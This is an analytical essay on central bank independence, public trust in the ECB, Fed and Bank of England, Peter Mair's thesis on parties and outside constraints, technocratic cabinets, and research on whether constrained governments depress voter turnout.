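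A politician can support a strict central banker and still pressure the same person before an election. Ronald Reagan publicly backed Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve known for fighting inflation, and reappointed him in 1983. Yet at least once, before the 1982 midterm elections, Reagan and his team pressed Volcker not to raise rates. Dziuda and Pflueger consider these actions consistent because a reputation for strictness keeps expected inflation low, and a little unexpected loosening before the vote would make the government look competent.

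Governments can also influence a central bank legally, by appointing a friendlier governor. Some economists describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that has lost formal control tries to regain it through appointments. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. Both actual and expected inflation were higher and less stable under governors appointed for political reasons. But long-term expectations rose only when the political appointee also held unorthodox views. This suggests that markets and the public can tolerate a political appointment if the new governor still follows conventional policy.

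Researchers have no very good measure of central banks' actual independence. Many count how often governors leave, assuming that a government that keeps replacing them is interfering. Jung and colleagues used this measure and found no significant link with money growth or credibility. They attribute this to the measure's flaws, since governors also leave for nonpolitical reasons. That is plausible, but it means the best evidence for independence is about what the law permits, even though the theory is about what politicians actually do. Eijffinger and de Haan describe legal independence as necessary but not sufficient for actual independence, which seems about right.

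### Savers, borrowers and owners of assets

Inflation, like interest rates, moves money between savers and borrowers. Unexpected inflation reduces the real value of debts, savings and fixed pensions. Rogoff's model includes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment but not the people who gain or lose from it, so it cannot show whether they would consider the trade-off fair.

After the financial crisis of 2008, asset owners became a bigger part of this argument. With interest rates already close to zero, central banks bought government bonds and other assets on a huge scale to support the economy. This raised the prices of assets, which belong mostly to the rich. In 2012 the Bank of England reported that its purchases had boosted household financial wealth held outside pension funds, 40 per cent of which belonged to the top 5 per cent of British households. Economists at the Bank later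 found that all the loosening of monetary policy between 2008 and 2014 had little effect on standard measures of inequality, because households had gained by broadly similar percentages. But the same percentage gain gives a wealthy household far more money, and people may notice the amounts rather than the percentages.

Schnabel accepts that central banks' asset purchases had "politically salient distributional consequences" and imposed losses on taxpayers when interest rates rose. She wants central banks to set a higher bar for using the purchases as a stimulus again.

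None of this shows that elected ministers would have acted differently, since they too might have wanted to prop up asset prices in a crisis. Michaël Aklin, Andreas Kern and Mario Negre argued in *Does Central Bank Independence Increase Inequality?* (2021) that independence itself increases inequality indirectly. A government that cannot call on its central bank has less room for redistribution, and it may deregulate finance to promote growth or weaken workers' bargaining power to hold down wages and prices. Politicians could choose otherwise at each step, so the effect on inequality is less certain than the effect on inflation, but it is a serious objection to treating interest rates as a purely technical matter.

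### What people know, and what their answers mean

Economists consider it very important to delegate control of inflation to central banks, but many citizens do not know whose job it is. *Trust in Central Banks*, a review by the ECB economist Ehrmann (2024), cites Dutch researchers who surveyed consumers in the Netherlands during the recent surge in inflation. Most held the government responsible for stable prices. When prices rose, the same consumers lost trust in politicians as well as in the central bank.

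Even a direct question about trust in the European Central Bank (ECB) may, for many people, simply measure what they think of Europe. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asks people whether they trust the EU, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the ECB. Between 1999 and 2023, slightly more than half of all respondents gave the same answer for all four. The share rose from 28 per cent in the first six years to 58 per cent by the last years.

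Another ECB survey also found an effect of question order. People reported more trust in the bank when asked about it early in the survey than when asked after questions that made them think about what the bank does. The difference was largest among those who felt they knew little about its policies. Their early answers seem to reflect a kind of goodwill towards an institution they have not thought about much.

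People who know more about a central bank generally trust it more, though perhaps because those who already trust it pay more attention to it. Ehrmann and two colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment. Telling consumers the ECB's inflation target made them more confident that it would keep prices stable, but the effect soon faded and did not appear among people with little financial knowledge. Explaining the reasons for the target raised confidence more, for longer, and among those people as well. People must be able to follow the explanation, however, and jargon puts off even readers with economics degrees.

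### How trust fell in two crises

In the ECB's first decade, the share of Europeans who tended to trust it exceeded the share who tended not to by about 20 to 30 percentage points. After the global financial crisis and the euro crisis, this difference fell to around −20. It recovered slowly and had still not returned to its old level at the end of 2023.

The ECB's legal position cannot explain the fall in trust, because its independence rests on a treaty, as it did when most people trusted the bank. Schnabel counts it among the most independent central banks in the world. The economy, however, had changed. Trust fell further in countries where banks were in worse trouble, and it followed national economic conditions more closely than those of the euro area as a whole, although the ECB sets policy for the whole area.

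Surveys differ on how much trust in the ECB fell in 2021–23. Eurobarometer shows little loss, but the Dutch survey and the ECB's own consumer survey both show a substantial drop. The ECB survey uses a scale from 0 to 10, and a finer scale can detect declines too small to turn trust into distrust. The decline was clear in Britain, where the Bank of England asks people whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In the early 2000s, the share who were satisfied exceeded the share who were dissatisfied by 40 to 50 percentage points. By the third quarter of 2023, the dissatisfied share was larger by 20 points.

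Ehrmann's review finds that people with higher incomes and more education tend to trust the ECB more, while women, the unemployed and people on the political left tend to trust it less. Trust rises with economic growth and falls with unemployment and government debt, although the ECB's mandate is to keep prices stable, not to control any of these. In data from 1999 to 2010, missing the inflation target had no separate effect on trust once researchers controlled for other economic conditions. Inflation was never far from the target in those years, and later work suggests that it lowers trust only when it rises enough to worry people.

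Inflation rates vary more widely among poorer countries. *Inflation and trust in the central bank in non-advanced economies* (Guillou, Salmon and Vertier, 2025) uses World Bank surveys of 37,119 people in 100 countries. An extra percentage point of inflation was associated with a fall in trust of 0.025 on a scale from 1 to 10, or 0.035 where the central bank had an inflation target. By that estimate, ten extra points of inflation would lower trust by about a third of a point even in a country with a target. Half the respondents were public servants, who may view official institutions more favourably than other people do, and low trust can itself raise inflation. Still, the larger effect in countries with a target is consistent with people judging a central bank by what it promised.

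People who trust the ECB tend to expect inflation closer to its target, which makes the target easier to hit. Politicians also find it harder to pressure a popular bank, so independence seems to protect a central bank best while the public likes its results. In 1974, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned his party that it could not win a public quarrel with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, because public opinion would side with the bank.

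### Partisanship and the Federal Reserve

In the United States, trust in the central bank also depends on which party people think it favours. Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, used 5,532 responses from an online survey of Americans on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. About 17 per cent thought that the Fed leaned towards the Democrats and 25 per cent that it leaned towards the Republicans. The share who thought it leaned Republican had been 15 per cent the previous April, before the expected president changed, and the Fed's legal structure had stayed the same since then.

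Kuang and colleagues compared where each person placed the Fed politically with that person's own party, counting independents with the party they felt closer to. Twelve per cent thought the Fed was on their own side, 31 per cent thought it was on the other side, and 57 per cent thought it was neutral. People who placed it on the other side had less trust in its ability to manage inflation and unemployment and less trust that it cared about the well-being of all Americans, and they rated it as less independent. Overall, Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in how independent they thought the Fed was.

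This pattern does not prove that partisanship causes distrust. People who dislike the Fed for other reasons may assume it sides with the other party. But some answers are hard to explain without partisanship. Republicans who thought the Fed was on their side tended to rate it as less independent of the government in setting policy and controlling its budget, yet they still trusted it. Kuang and colleagues suggest that they may not have minded because Trump was about to take office.

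The experiment itself tested whether information could help. The team randomly assigned participants to read nothing extra or one of three short texts:

- The text on structure explained that governors serve 14-year terms and that both Republicans and Democrats sit on the committee that sets rates.
- The text on goals described high employment and stable prices as nonpartisan aims that benefit everyone.
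- The text on performance described how the Fed had raised rates quickly and inflation had come down from 9 per cent to about 3.

Everyone then read the same news about the Fed's latest decision. All three texts made people give this news more weight when they revised their forecasts of long-run inflation, and the text on performance had the largest effect. About 70 per cent of participants responded to a follow-up a week later. All three groups were still more likely than the control group to call the Fed politically neutral, especially those who had read about its structure. People who had read about structure or goals were also more likely to have gained trust that the Fed cares about ordinary Americans.

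None of the texts clearly raised trust in the Fed's ability, not even the one about its success against inflation. Perhaps people who had just lived through 9 per cent inflation had already made up their minds about how well the Fed had done. Only the text on goals made people think the Fed was more independent. The text on structure did not, although it described the arrangements that are meant to make the Fed independent.

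Kuang and colleagues present the results as favorable to central banks, and the effects on perceived neutrality are encouraging because they were still present a week later. But for trust and independence, the team counted only whether a person's score had gone up, not by how much. These results also do not show whether information narrowed the gap between people who saw the Fed as friendly and people who saw it as hostile.

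### Who would set interest rates instead?

A person can distrust a central bank and still prefer it to the alternative. In *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) suspected that many Americans who wanted to weaken the Fed had never considered who would gain its power. They ran an online experiment on 6 August 2024, aiming for 1,500 participants. Joe Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race two weeks earlier, which left the outcome very uncertain.

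Participants read how the Fed sets interest rates and what makes it independent, then gave their opinion of that independence. Nearly half wanted to keep it as it was, about 30 per cent wanted less, and under 20 per cent wanted more. Party and income were weak predictors of these views.

The team then randomly divided participants into four groups. One group received no information about who would gain power. Another read that if the Fed lost independence, the President would probably gain influence and might, in an extreme case, set interest rates. The other two groups read the same text plus election news, which made a Trump victory seem likely in one group and a Kamala Harris victory seem likely in the other. Everyone then answered the question about independence again.

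Learning that the President would gain power increased support for independence by 24 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Across all the groups that read about the President, the effect was 41 per cent of a standard deviation among people who could later remember this information. This is a sizeable change from reading a couple of sentences, and it suggests that some opponents of independence have not thought about what would replace it.

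Among people who identified with a party, reading that the President would gain power and that the other side would probably win raised support for independence by more than 0.44 standard deviations. Support rose by only 0.15 standard deviations if the news favoured their own side. The researchers had planned to compare these groups with people who had read about the President but not the election. In that comparison, news of a likely victory for one's own side reduced support by 0.13 standard deviations, while news of a likely defeat had no statistically significant effect. Democrats accounted for most of the difference, perhaps because Republicans already expected Trump to win and a paragraph could not easily change their minds.

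Trump's victory allowed a second test, for which the team resurveyed 1,022 of the original participants. Democrats now supported central bank independence more than they had in August, and Republicans supported it less. DiGiuseppe and colleagues acknowledge that much else had happened in those three months, but it is difficult to think of another event that would have moved the two parties in opposite directions. Personal finances do not explain the pattern well either. Republicans and Democrats had very similar preferences about interest rates, and people who wanted lower rates responded to the information much as others did.

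Citizens seem to see central bank independence more as a way to keep power from a particular president than as a solution to time inconsistency. Their view is partly principled, because learning about the President raised support for independence in both parties, even among Republicans when they expected Trump to win. But that support weakens when their own party is about to take office, and a government that wants to weaken a central bank has usually just won an election.

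Together with the European figures, the two experiments suggest that trust in a central bank depends more on its results and on people's party loyalties than on its institutional design. Trust in the ECB collapsed while its treaty stayed the same, and Americans changed their minds about the Fed when the presidency was about to change hands. Design still matters indirectly, since it may produce better results, and the text on the Fed's structure made people more likely to think it neutral. The partisan effect may not hold outside the United States, because American politics is unusually polarised and the ECB has no single president or governing party behind it for voters to like or dislike.

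### Elections, turnout and efficacy

Hardly any research directly tests whether central bank independence makes people less likely to vote or less confident that politics responds to them. The closest evidence concerns who wins elections. Dziuda and Pflueger argue that a strict central bank helps the incumbent government, even a rather poor one. As in Alesina and Tabellini's model, cautious voters favour an incumbent they know over an unknown challenger, and a strict bank adds to this advantage. It limits the inflation that a weak incumbent would otherwise cause, so voters lose less by keeping it in office. It also does less to protect jobs if the challenger turns out to be worse, so change becomes riskier.

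Data from 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998 fit this account. A central bank mandate for price stability that was one standard deviation stronger was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance that a political leader won re-election. Countries whose mandates became stricter when they adopted the euro also saw larger increases in re-election. Dziuda and Pflueger do not claim to have proved causation, and countries that joined the euro were changing in many other ways at the time. But if their account is right, delegation can make it harder to vote out a mediocre government without anyone losing the right to vote or noticing a loss of influence.

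Surveys of trust cannot fill the gap, because people can trust a central bank completely and still feel they have no influence over it. Others may vote because they think it incompetent, to support a party that promises to limit its powers.

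## Parties between voters' wishes and outside commitments

A voter who wants to limit a central bank's powers needs a party that will promise to do so and can keep the promise in office. No eurozone government could keep that promise on its own, because the European Central Bank's powers rest on a treaty. The Irish political scientist Peter Mair thought that similar difficulties had spread far beyond monetary policy. He argued that parties were losing the ability to represent voters and govern at the same time, and that this was a main source of discontent in Western democracies.

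### Mair's argument

Voters expect a government to be responsive, which means doing what they now want. They also expect it to be responsible, which means honouring commitments, keeping to rules and providing for long-term needs. These duties have always conflicted at times, as when a party promises higher pensions and finds on taking office that the money has gone. Mair (2009), in *Representative versus Responsible Government*, argued that they were becoming incompatible. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

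1. Outside commitments have grown. A new government takes over treaties, debts, laws and spending programmes that it did not choose, and it has to keep the confidence of investors and other governments.
2. Public opinion has become harder to read. When many voters belonged to a union or church with close ties to a party, its leaders had a fair idea of what those voters wanted.
3. Parties can no longer manage the conflict. A party with a large, loyal membership could ask its supporters to put up with a disappointment, and members would defend the decision to their neighbours. A party with few members has little more than television and advertising.

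The last step matters most, because outside constraints are not new. Britain's Labour government cut spending in 1976 to get a loan from the IMF. In Mair's view, parties could no longer persuade voters to accept such constraints as a normal part of politics.

Mair applied the argument to Ireland in *Bini Smaghi vs. the Parties* (2011), whose title refers to a member of the ECB's Executive Board. Ireland had accepted loans from the EU and the IMF in late 2010. A few months later the governing party, Fianna Fáil, was voted out and lost nearly three quarters of its seats, but the new coalition took over the loan agreement and largely kept to it. Mair used the case to question the usual account of the chain of delegation, since Irish ministers also had to satisfy lenders who could withhold the next payment.

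Mair (2006), in *Ruling the Void*, had already described parties as becoming "appendages of the state". They now drew much of their money from public subsidies, and their leading figures held public office rather than organising in the country at large. Mair was expanding the article into a book when he died in 2011. According to Streeck's *The Politics of Exit*, the core arguments were in place by then, and Mair's friend Francis Mulhern put the rest together for publication in 2013.

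In the book's introduction, which Merrick (2015) republished in *Peter Mair on the death of parliamentary democracy*, Mair worried more about indifference to politicians than about distrust of them, because someone who hates the prime minister still thinks the prime minister matters. He also noticed that experts were losing interest in party politics at about the same time as voters. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, proposed extending the Fed's independence to other areas of policy. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that politicians who face an election every few years cannot commit themselves to long-term solutions. Mair feared a spiral in which democracies adapt to weak parties by relying on them less, which weakens the parties further.

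### Shrinking memberships

Party membership figures support Mair's claim that parties have lost touch with society. With Ingrid van Biezen and Thomas Poguntke, he collected data from 27 European democracies, which they published in 2012. By the late 2000s, an average of 4.7 per cent of the electorate belonged to a party. The share ranged from about 17 per cent in Austria to under 1 per cent in Latvia. In Britain it fell from 4.1 per cent in 1980 to 1.2 per cent in 2008. British membership was already well below its peak by 1980, since the Conservatives alone had claimed 2.8 million members in the early 1950s.

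More recent British figures are mixed. The House of Commons Library estimated that members of the three main parties made up 0.8 per cent of the electorate in 2013 and about 1.5 per cent in 2022. Under Jeremy Corbyn, Labour grew to more than half a million members, many of whom had joined to support him, but its membership fell to about 333,000 by the end of 2024. People will evidently still join a party when membership gives them a say in something they care about, though they may not remain members.

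Party leaders can learn what voters want from opinion polls, so falling membership does not prove that parties have stopped representing people. But Mair thought that members used to persuade people to accept unwelcome decisions, and leaders cannot use polls to do that.

### Greece in 2015

Greece had depended since 2010 on loans from eurozone governments and the IMF, which demanded spending cuts and economic reforms in return. On 25 January 2015 the radical-left party Syriza won an election with 36 per cent of the vote. Its leader, Alexis Tsipras, had promised to end austerity and keep the euro. Within days Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the European Commission, told a French newspaper that there could be no democratic choice against the European treaties.

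In February the new government obtained a four-month extension of the loans by accepting most of the existing conditions. Talks about new terms broke down in June, and Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' latest offer, which he urged Greeks to reject. The ECB then refused to increase the emergency lending that was keeping Greek banks supplied with cash. The government closed the banks, limited withdrawals to €60 a day and missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the offer.

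Eight days later, after an all-night summit, Tsipras agreed to a third loan programme of up to €86 billion, on terms that were in several respects stricter than those in the referendum. More than 40 of Syriza's MPs refused to support it in August, so he needed opposition votes to pass it. He resigned, then won another election in September with 35 per cent of the vote on a lower turnout. The Syriza rebels, who were prepared to leave the euro, formed their own party, which won no seats.

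Greeks had voted against austerity twice in six months but got more of it, much as Mair would have predicted. The case also shows how a delegated body can limit a government's choices without giving it orders. The ECB did not tell Greece to sign, but the banks could not reopen without its emergency lending.

Yet Greece could in principle have left the euro, and Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed a "time-out" of at least five years. A new Greek currency would have fallen sharply, making imports more expensive and debts in euros harder to repay. Polls consistently found that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. They also wanted an end to austerity, but the lenders would not allow both. Tsipras gave up the aim that voters probably cared about less, and they re-elected him in September, so he did not simply ignore their wishes. However, no party with a realistic chance of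 governing offered voters a way out of the agreement at that election.

German and Slovak ministers were responding to their own voters when they took a hard line, since many of them objected to lending Greece more money. The outside constraint on Greece therefore came partly from democratic politics in other countries. Greece was also an extreme case, because a government that has run out of money has far fewer options than one that can still borrow.

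### Why parties appoint technocrats

Parties sometimes respond to such pressure by letting an outsider lead the government. In November 2011 Silvio Berlusconi resigned as Italy's prime minister after the interest rate on the country's ten-year bonds passed 7 per cent. His successor, Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, chose a cabinet without party politicians. At the end of October, Greece's prime minister, George Papandreou, had proposed a referendum on a bailout. He dropped the idea within days under pressure from other eurozone leaders, and in November he made way for Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, who governed mainly with party politicians. Mario Draghi, a former ECB president, became Italy's prime minister in 2021 after a coalition collapsed during the pandemic. He also governed mainly with party politicians, though about a third of his ministers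 were independents.

One reason for such appointments, as for independent central banks, is credibility. Investors are more likely to believe a promise of spending cuts from someone who does not expect to face the voters. Several countries chose technocrats after the financial crisis to show that they were serious about their budgets, according to research cited in *Who wants technocrats* (Chiru and Enyedi 2021). An outsider can also be the only person rival parties will agree on. If the main parties all support the same unpopular measures, none can easily gain by attacking the others, and each can hope that voters will blame the technocrat.

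Parties keep much more control over a technocratic cabinet than over a central bank. Monti and Draghi both depended on a majority in parliament, and both resigned after parties in that majority withdrew their support.

Parties that govern together in this way can lose votes, because dissatisfied voters look for a party that stayed out. Monti led his own alliance into the 2013 election and won about a tenth of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, which had attacked the whole political class, won a quarter. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the only large party that had refused to join Draghi's coalition, came first in 2022. But her party had been gaining support before Draghi took office, so his government cannot explain all of its success.

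### Who wants experts in charge

Many citizens like the idea of government by experts. Chiru and Enyedi analysed a summer 2017 online survey of 10,719 people in nine European and Latin American countries. Respondents said whether their country would be better governed if politicians "got out of the way" and non-political experts became ministers, and whether experts should make political decisions. Support was highest in Romania, the Netherlands and Brazil and lowest in Switzerland, but no country had a majority that rejected technocrats.

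People with low external efficacy were more in favour. They tended to agree, for example, that people like them have no say in what the government does. On a support scale from 0 to 1, people with the lowest efficacy scored about 0.15 higher than otherwise similar people with the highest. The difference between people with the most and least authoritarian values, measured by questions about obedience in children and harsher sentences, was about 0.20. Only these two characteristics predicted support in all nine countries.

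A survey taken at one time cannot show whether low efficacy makes people want experts or whether rule by experts lowers efficacy. The first explanation is plausible, since people who already feel powerless would see little to lose in giving up elected ministers. Support was somewhat higher in countries that had already had full technocratic cabinets, which fits either explanation. Some people may also have agreed that politicians should get out of the way simply because they were annoyed with them.

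Supporters of technocracy were generally still engaged in public life. They tended to have more education and to belong to more clubs and associations. Across the whole sample, dissatisfaction with democracy was not clearly linked to support for technocracy. In Britain, Switzerland and Brazil, however, people who were more satisfied with democracy were keener on experts. Some of them may want expertise to improve party government rather than replace it.

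### What populists and technocrats share

The political scientist Daniele Caramani argued in 2017 that populists and technocrats both reject the work of parties, which represent different groups and bargain on their behalf, because both assume that society has a single common good. Populists find it in the will of the people, which they say politicians should follow, while technocrats find it by reasoning and want politicians to follow the evidence. Populists stress responsiveness and neglect responsibility, and technocrats do the reverse.

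Technocracy and populism attract somewhat different people. Chiru and Enyedi cite a survey of nine European countries in which Caramani and Eri Bertsou found that supporters of technocracy had more education and more trust in politics than populists did.

Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue in *Technopopulism* (2021) that politicians increasingly combine populist and technocratic appeals. A party that once claimed to represent workers or Catholics now claims to speak for everyone and to know what works. The Five Star Movement treated the pooled knowledge of ordinary citizens online as a kind of expertise, and in France Emmanuel Macron presented himself as a capable outsider to the old parties. The book also cites New Labour, where Mair had already noticed the same combination. Tony Blair told the BBC in 2000 that he "was never really in politics". His colleague Lord Falconer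 called depoliticizing key decisions "a vital element in bringing power closer to the people".

The concept is difficult to apply because nearly every party that wants to win an election claims to be competent and to have broad appeal. It is more useful for describing movements such as Macron's, which began without roots in any particular social group, than for describing older parties that still have a recognisable base.

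### Do parties still keep their promises?

Mair called party competition "so lacking in meaning" that parties might no longer be able to sustain democracy. If so, what parties promise should make little difference. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) examined 7,770 specific promises by parties that went on to govern in 12 countries between the 1970s and the 2010s. Researchers who knew each country judged that the parties had at least partly kept 61 per cent of them. The figure was 86 per cent for single-party governments in Britain and 57 per cent for parties in Dutch coalitions. Parties also continued to promise different things, with the left more likely to offer new spending and the right to offer cuts.

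This is a better record than most voters would guess, and it is evidence against Mair's bleakest claims. However, the measure is generous. A party that promised to cut a tax from 25 to 20 per cent but cut it only to 23 would have partly kept its promise. Each promise also counts equally, although voters may care more about one broken promise on pensions than ten kept promises on planning rules.

Schneider and Thomson also found support for Mair's view of outside constraints. They used an index of economic globalisation that covers trade, investment and the rules governing both. After allowing for coalitions, economic growth and other influences, they estimated that a promise had an 81 per cent chance of being at least partly kept where globalisation was very low for the sample, and a 50 per cent chance where it was fairly high. Globalisation affected left-wing parties more than right-wing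 ones, presumably because investors more often dislike left-wing promises. Flows of goods and money had a clearer effect than treaties and other formal rules.

But the share of promises that parties keep has not clearly fallen over the decades, even though globalisation has increased. Either something else made promises easier to keep, or the estimated effect is too large.

Voters do not seem to make allowances for these constraints. Across 69 elections in 14 countries, governing parties that broke more promises lost more votes, but the link was statistically significant only where globalisation was average or higher. Voters therefore punished broken promises most where promises were hardest to keep. Schneider and Thomson suggest that when the economy depends heavily on events abroad, voters can learn less from it about how well a government has done, so they judge the government's competence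 by its promises instead. That is plausible, but 69 elections is a small sample, and countries with open economies differ in other ways too.

Their experiment tested more directly whether an outside shock excuses a broken promise. In 2024, 1,407 Americans read about a fictional state politician who shared their party and their view on tax breaks for large companies. He had promised to act on that view, and participants then learned whether he had voted as promised. They rated him 6.75 out of 10 on average if he had kept his word and 4.37 if he had broken it. Other participants also read that circumstances had changed, because companies had started moving abroad or overseas markets had slumped, and they rated him 4.81 if he had broken his promise. The shock raised his rating by less than half a point, even though participants read about it as a fact and not as the politician's own claim.

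A party can protect itself by making vaguer promises. In 293 English-language manifestos from six countries, Schneider and Thomson found vaguer language where economies were more open. In another part of their experiment, voters were more forgiving when a politician broke a vague promise. Parties can also avoid a subject. Turnbull-Dugarte, in *The impact of EU intervention on political parties' politicisation of Europe*, studied 339 manifestos from 12 eurozone countries between 2002 and 2017. After the financial crisis, parties gave more attention to the EU only in countries that had not accepted a bailout. Bailouts were associated with less attention to the EU, although they had greatly increased its influence over national budgets. Perhaps parties saw no point in discussing what they could not change, or perhaps they used the space to discuss unemployment and cuts.

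Politicians can also exaggerate how little choice they have. Britain's Conservatives promised in 2010 to bring net migration below 100,000 a year, but by 2015 it had passed 330,000. Ministers often pointed to one obstacle, the right of EU citizens to move to Britain. After leaving the EU, Britain ended that right, but net migration rose above 900,000 in 2023. Most of the new arrivals came from outside the EU, under visa rules the government had written.

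## Whether people vote less when governments have less choice

A party that cannot keep its promises gives its supporters less reason to vote for it, and perhaps less reason to vote at all. In *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025) find that turnout has clearly declined in 13 of 20 Western European countries since the Second World War. Peter Mair saw falling turnout as a sign that elections were losing their importance. Yet the standard theory of why people vote implies that a loss of choice should make almost no difference to turnout.

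### The calculus of voting

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs described voting as a decision in which people weigh benefits against costs. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the idea its usual form in 1968:

*R* = *pB* − *C* + *D*

*R* is the voter's overall reward, and a person votes if it is greater than zero. *B* is how much better off the voter would be if their preferred side won, and *p* is the chance that a single vote decides the election. *C* is the time and effort voting takes. *D* is whatever people get from the act of voting itself, such as the feeling of having done their duty.

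When a government has fewer options, *B*, the benefit to a voter of the right result, is smaller because less depends on who wins. But *B* is multiplied by *p*, the chance that her vote decides the election, which is tiny in a national election. Suppose the right result would be worth £10,000 to her and she has one chance in 5 million of deciding it. Voting takes £5 worth of her time and gives her £6 worth of satisfaction.

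| | *pB* | *C* | *D* | *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | £0.002 | £5 | £6 | £1.002 |
| *B* falls by half | £0.001 | £5 | £6 | £1.001 |
| *D* falls by a quarter | £0.002 | £5 | £4.50 | −£0.498 |

Suppose that halving what is at stake in an election lowers a voter's expected benefit from voting by a tenth of a penny. She still votes, but she would stay at home if she lost a quarter of the satisfaction she gets from the act of voting.

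Without *D*, neither she nor almost anyone else would ever vote. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting. *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout* reviews several attempts to solve it, including one that assumes voters care about other people. If victory for her side would be worth £100 to each of 60 million people, and she values a stranger's pound at a tenth of a penny, *B* rises to £6 million and *pB* to £1.20. Halving *pB* could keep a wavering voter at home. Among people who think mainly of themselves, however, a loss of choice would have to reduce turnout in some other way.

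Having less choice in government could weaken *D*, the sense of duty to vote. Nils Steiner (2010), in *Economic globalization and voter turnout in established democracies*, based his argument on the idea that citizens know when their government is constrained and take this into account. In his view, the duty to vote depends on elections having consequences, because it is a duty to take part in democratic decisions. If an election decides nothing, it is hard to see what duty voting fulfils.

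Parties and other groups could also do less to get people to the polls. They spend money on campaigns and knock on doors because they want to control policy, so they have less reason to do so when there is less policy to control. Voters may then stay at home because nobody asked them to vote, even if they know nothing about the constraints on the government.

Neither effect is certain. People may keep voting out of habit after their original reasons for voting are gone, and they turn out in large numbers in some elections that offer no real choice.

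### Open economies

Steiner compared parliamentary elections in 23 established democracies between 1965 and 2006 and found that turnout was lower where the economy was more integrated into world markets. According to Pacific Standard's *Does Globalization Depress Voter Participation?*, the result held for three measures of integration, and Steiner concluded that globalisation was a central cause of the decline in turnout.

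Marshall and Fisher (2013), in *Compensation or Constraint?*, reran his models and found no significant effect once they compared each country only with itself at other times. This is a serious problem for the original result. Switzerland, for example, has an open economy and very low turnout, but its turnout could be low for unrelated reasons.

Their own study covered 23 OECD countries from 1970 to 2007. They compared each country only with itself. They also removed each country's long-run trend in turnout, because any two things that change steadily over the same decades will seem to be related. They treated trade and foreign ownership separately because they expected governments to worry more about investors, who can sell shares within minutes of an unwelcome budget, than about trade, which changes slowly.

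The results matched this expectation. Foreign shareholdings had the largest effect, and when they doubled, turnout was about 1.7 percentage points lower. New direct investment, such as the purchase of a whole company, was also associated with lower turnout. The effect of the accumulated stock of such investment was less robust, and trade had no clear effect. Turnout fell by 8.9 points in the average country over the period, and by the study's estimates, the growth of foreign shareholdings could account for 6.1 of those points.

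That figure is less impressive country by country. The estimates imply that shareholdings should have cut turnout in Denmark by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 0.6. In Portugal they imply a fall of 6.6 points, but turnout fell by 27.4, probably in large part because almost everyone had voted in the first free elections after the dictatorship. Across all the countries, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.16. Other influences on turnout could hide a real effect, but if shareholdings caused two thirds of the average decline, the predictions should better match where turnout fell most.

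Marshall and Fisher also cannot show that people stayed at home because their government had less choice. They did find that governments spent less as foreign ownership grew, and that turnout was lower when governments spent less, but this indirect effect on turnout was only about a twentieth the size of foreign ownership's direct effect. Steiner and Martin (2012), in *Economic Integration, Party Polarisation and Electoral Turnout*, propose another explanation, that open economies push parties closer together on economic policy and voters see less to choose between. However, Jack Vowles found in surveys from 40 countries that people in more open economies were no less likely to think it matters who is in power. If he is right, voters' awareness that governments have less choice is unlikely to explain much of the decline in turnout.

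### What British voters believed in 2001

A more direct test is to ask people how much power they think their government has. In *Economic Globalisation, the Perceived Room to Manoeuvre of National Governments*, Steiner (2014) used a survey of 2,333 people interviewed after the British election of 2001, when turnout fell by 12 points to 59 per cent. Labour had spent years telling voters that a global economy limited what any government could do. When asked how much influence British governments have on Britain's economy "in today's worldwide economy", nearly half of those who answered chose "not very much" or "hardly any".

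People who thought the government had a great deal of influence were about 11 percentage points more likely to say they had voted than otherwise similar people who thought it had hardly any. They were also 15 points more likely to say it makes a great deal of difference who wins. These estimates cover only the roughly 1,400 people who placed themselves on a left-right scale. In the whole sample, with every control included, the link with voting was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

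Steiner expected constraint to matter most to the left, since globalisation was supposed to rule out high taxes on companies and generous benefits. The difference in voting was 15 points among people on the left and in the centre and 5 points among people on the right, but this contrast could easily be due to chance. The contrast in whether people thought elections matter was less likely to be due to chance, with a difference of 22 points among the left and centre and 3 points among the right.

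People who think the government is powerless may conclude that elections are unimportant and so stay at home. Consistent with this, beliefs about the government's influence no longer had a significant effect of their own on turnout once Steiner accounted for people's views on whether it matters who wins. But a general dislike of politics could produce both beliefs and the failure to vote. Steiner's controls for political interest, party loyalty, a sense of duty and several other attitudes make this less likely but do not rule it out. The survey also has a weakness common in research on turnout, as 77 per cent of respondents said they had voted, 18 points more than the official figure.

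If Steiner's interpretation is correct, politicians can lower turnout by saying that governments are constrained, whether or not they are. A government could discourage its own supporters from voting by persuading them that it has no choice.

### The euro crisis and educated voters

The financial crisis let researchers study governments whose policy choices had narrowed within a few years. *Participation in hard times* (Häusermann, Kurer and Wüest, 2018) reports that turnout fell from 76 to 69 per cent in Spain, from 84 to 75 in Italy and from 89 to 79 in Cyprus between the last election before 2008 and a later one. Poverty and unemployment could explain why poorer people stopped voting, but not why educated people, who mostly kept their jobs, stopped too.

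Häusermann and colleagues thought that educated voters were more likely to understand how little the next government would be able to do. They tested this with European Social Survey data on about 103,000 respondents in 28 countries between 2006 and 2012. They used three measures of how constrained a government was: its deficit, the interest rate on its bonds, and whether it was subject to bailout conditions.

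Education is normally one of the best predictors of voting. In countries where governments faced little constraint, the most educated people were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to vote than the least educated. In the most constrained countries, including Greece, Portugal, Hungary and Ireland, education made no difference.

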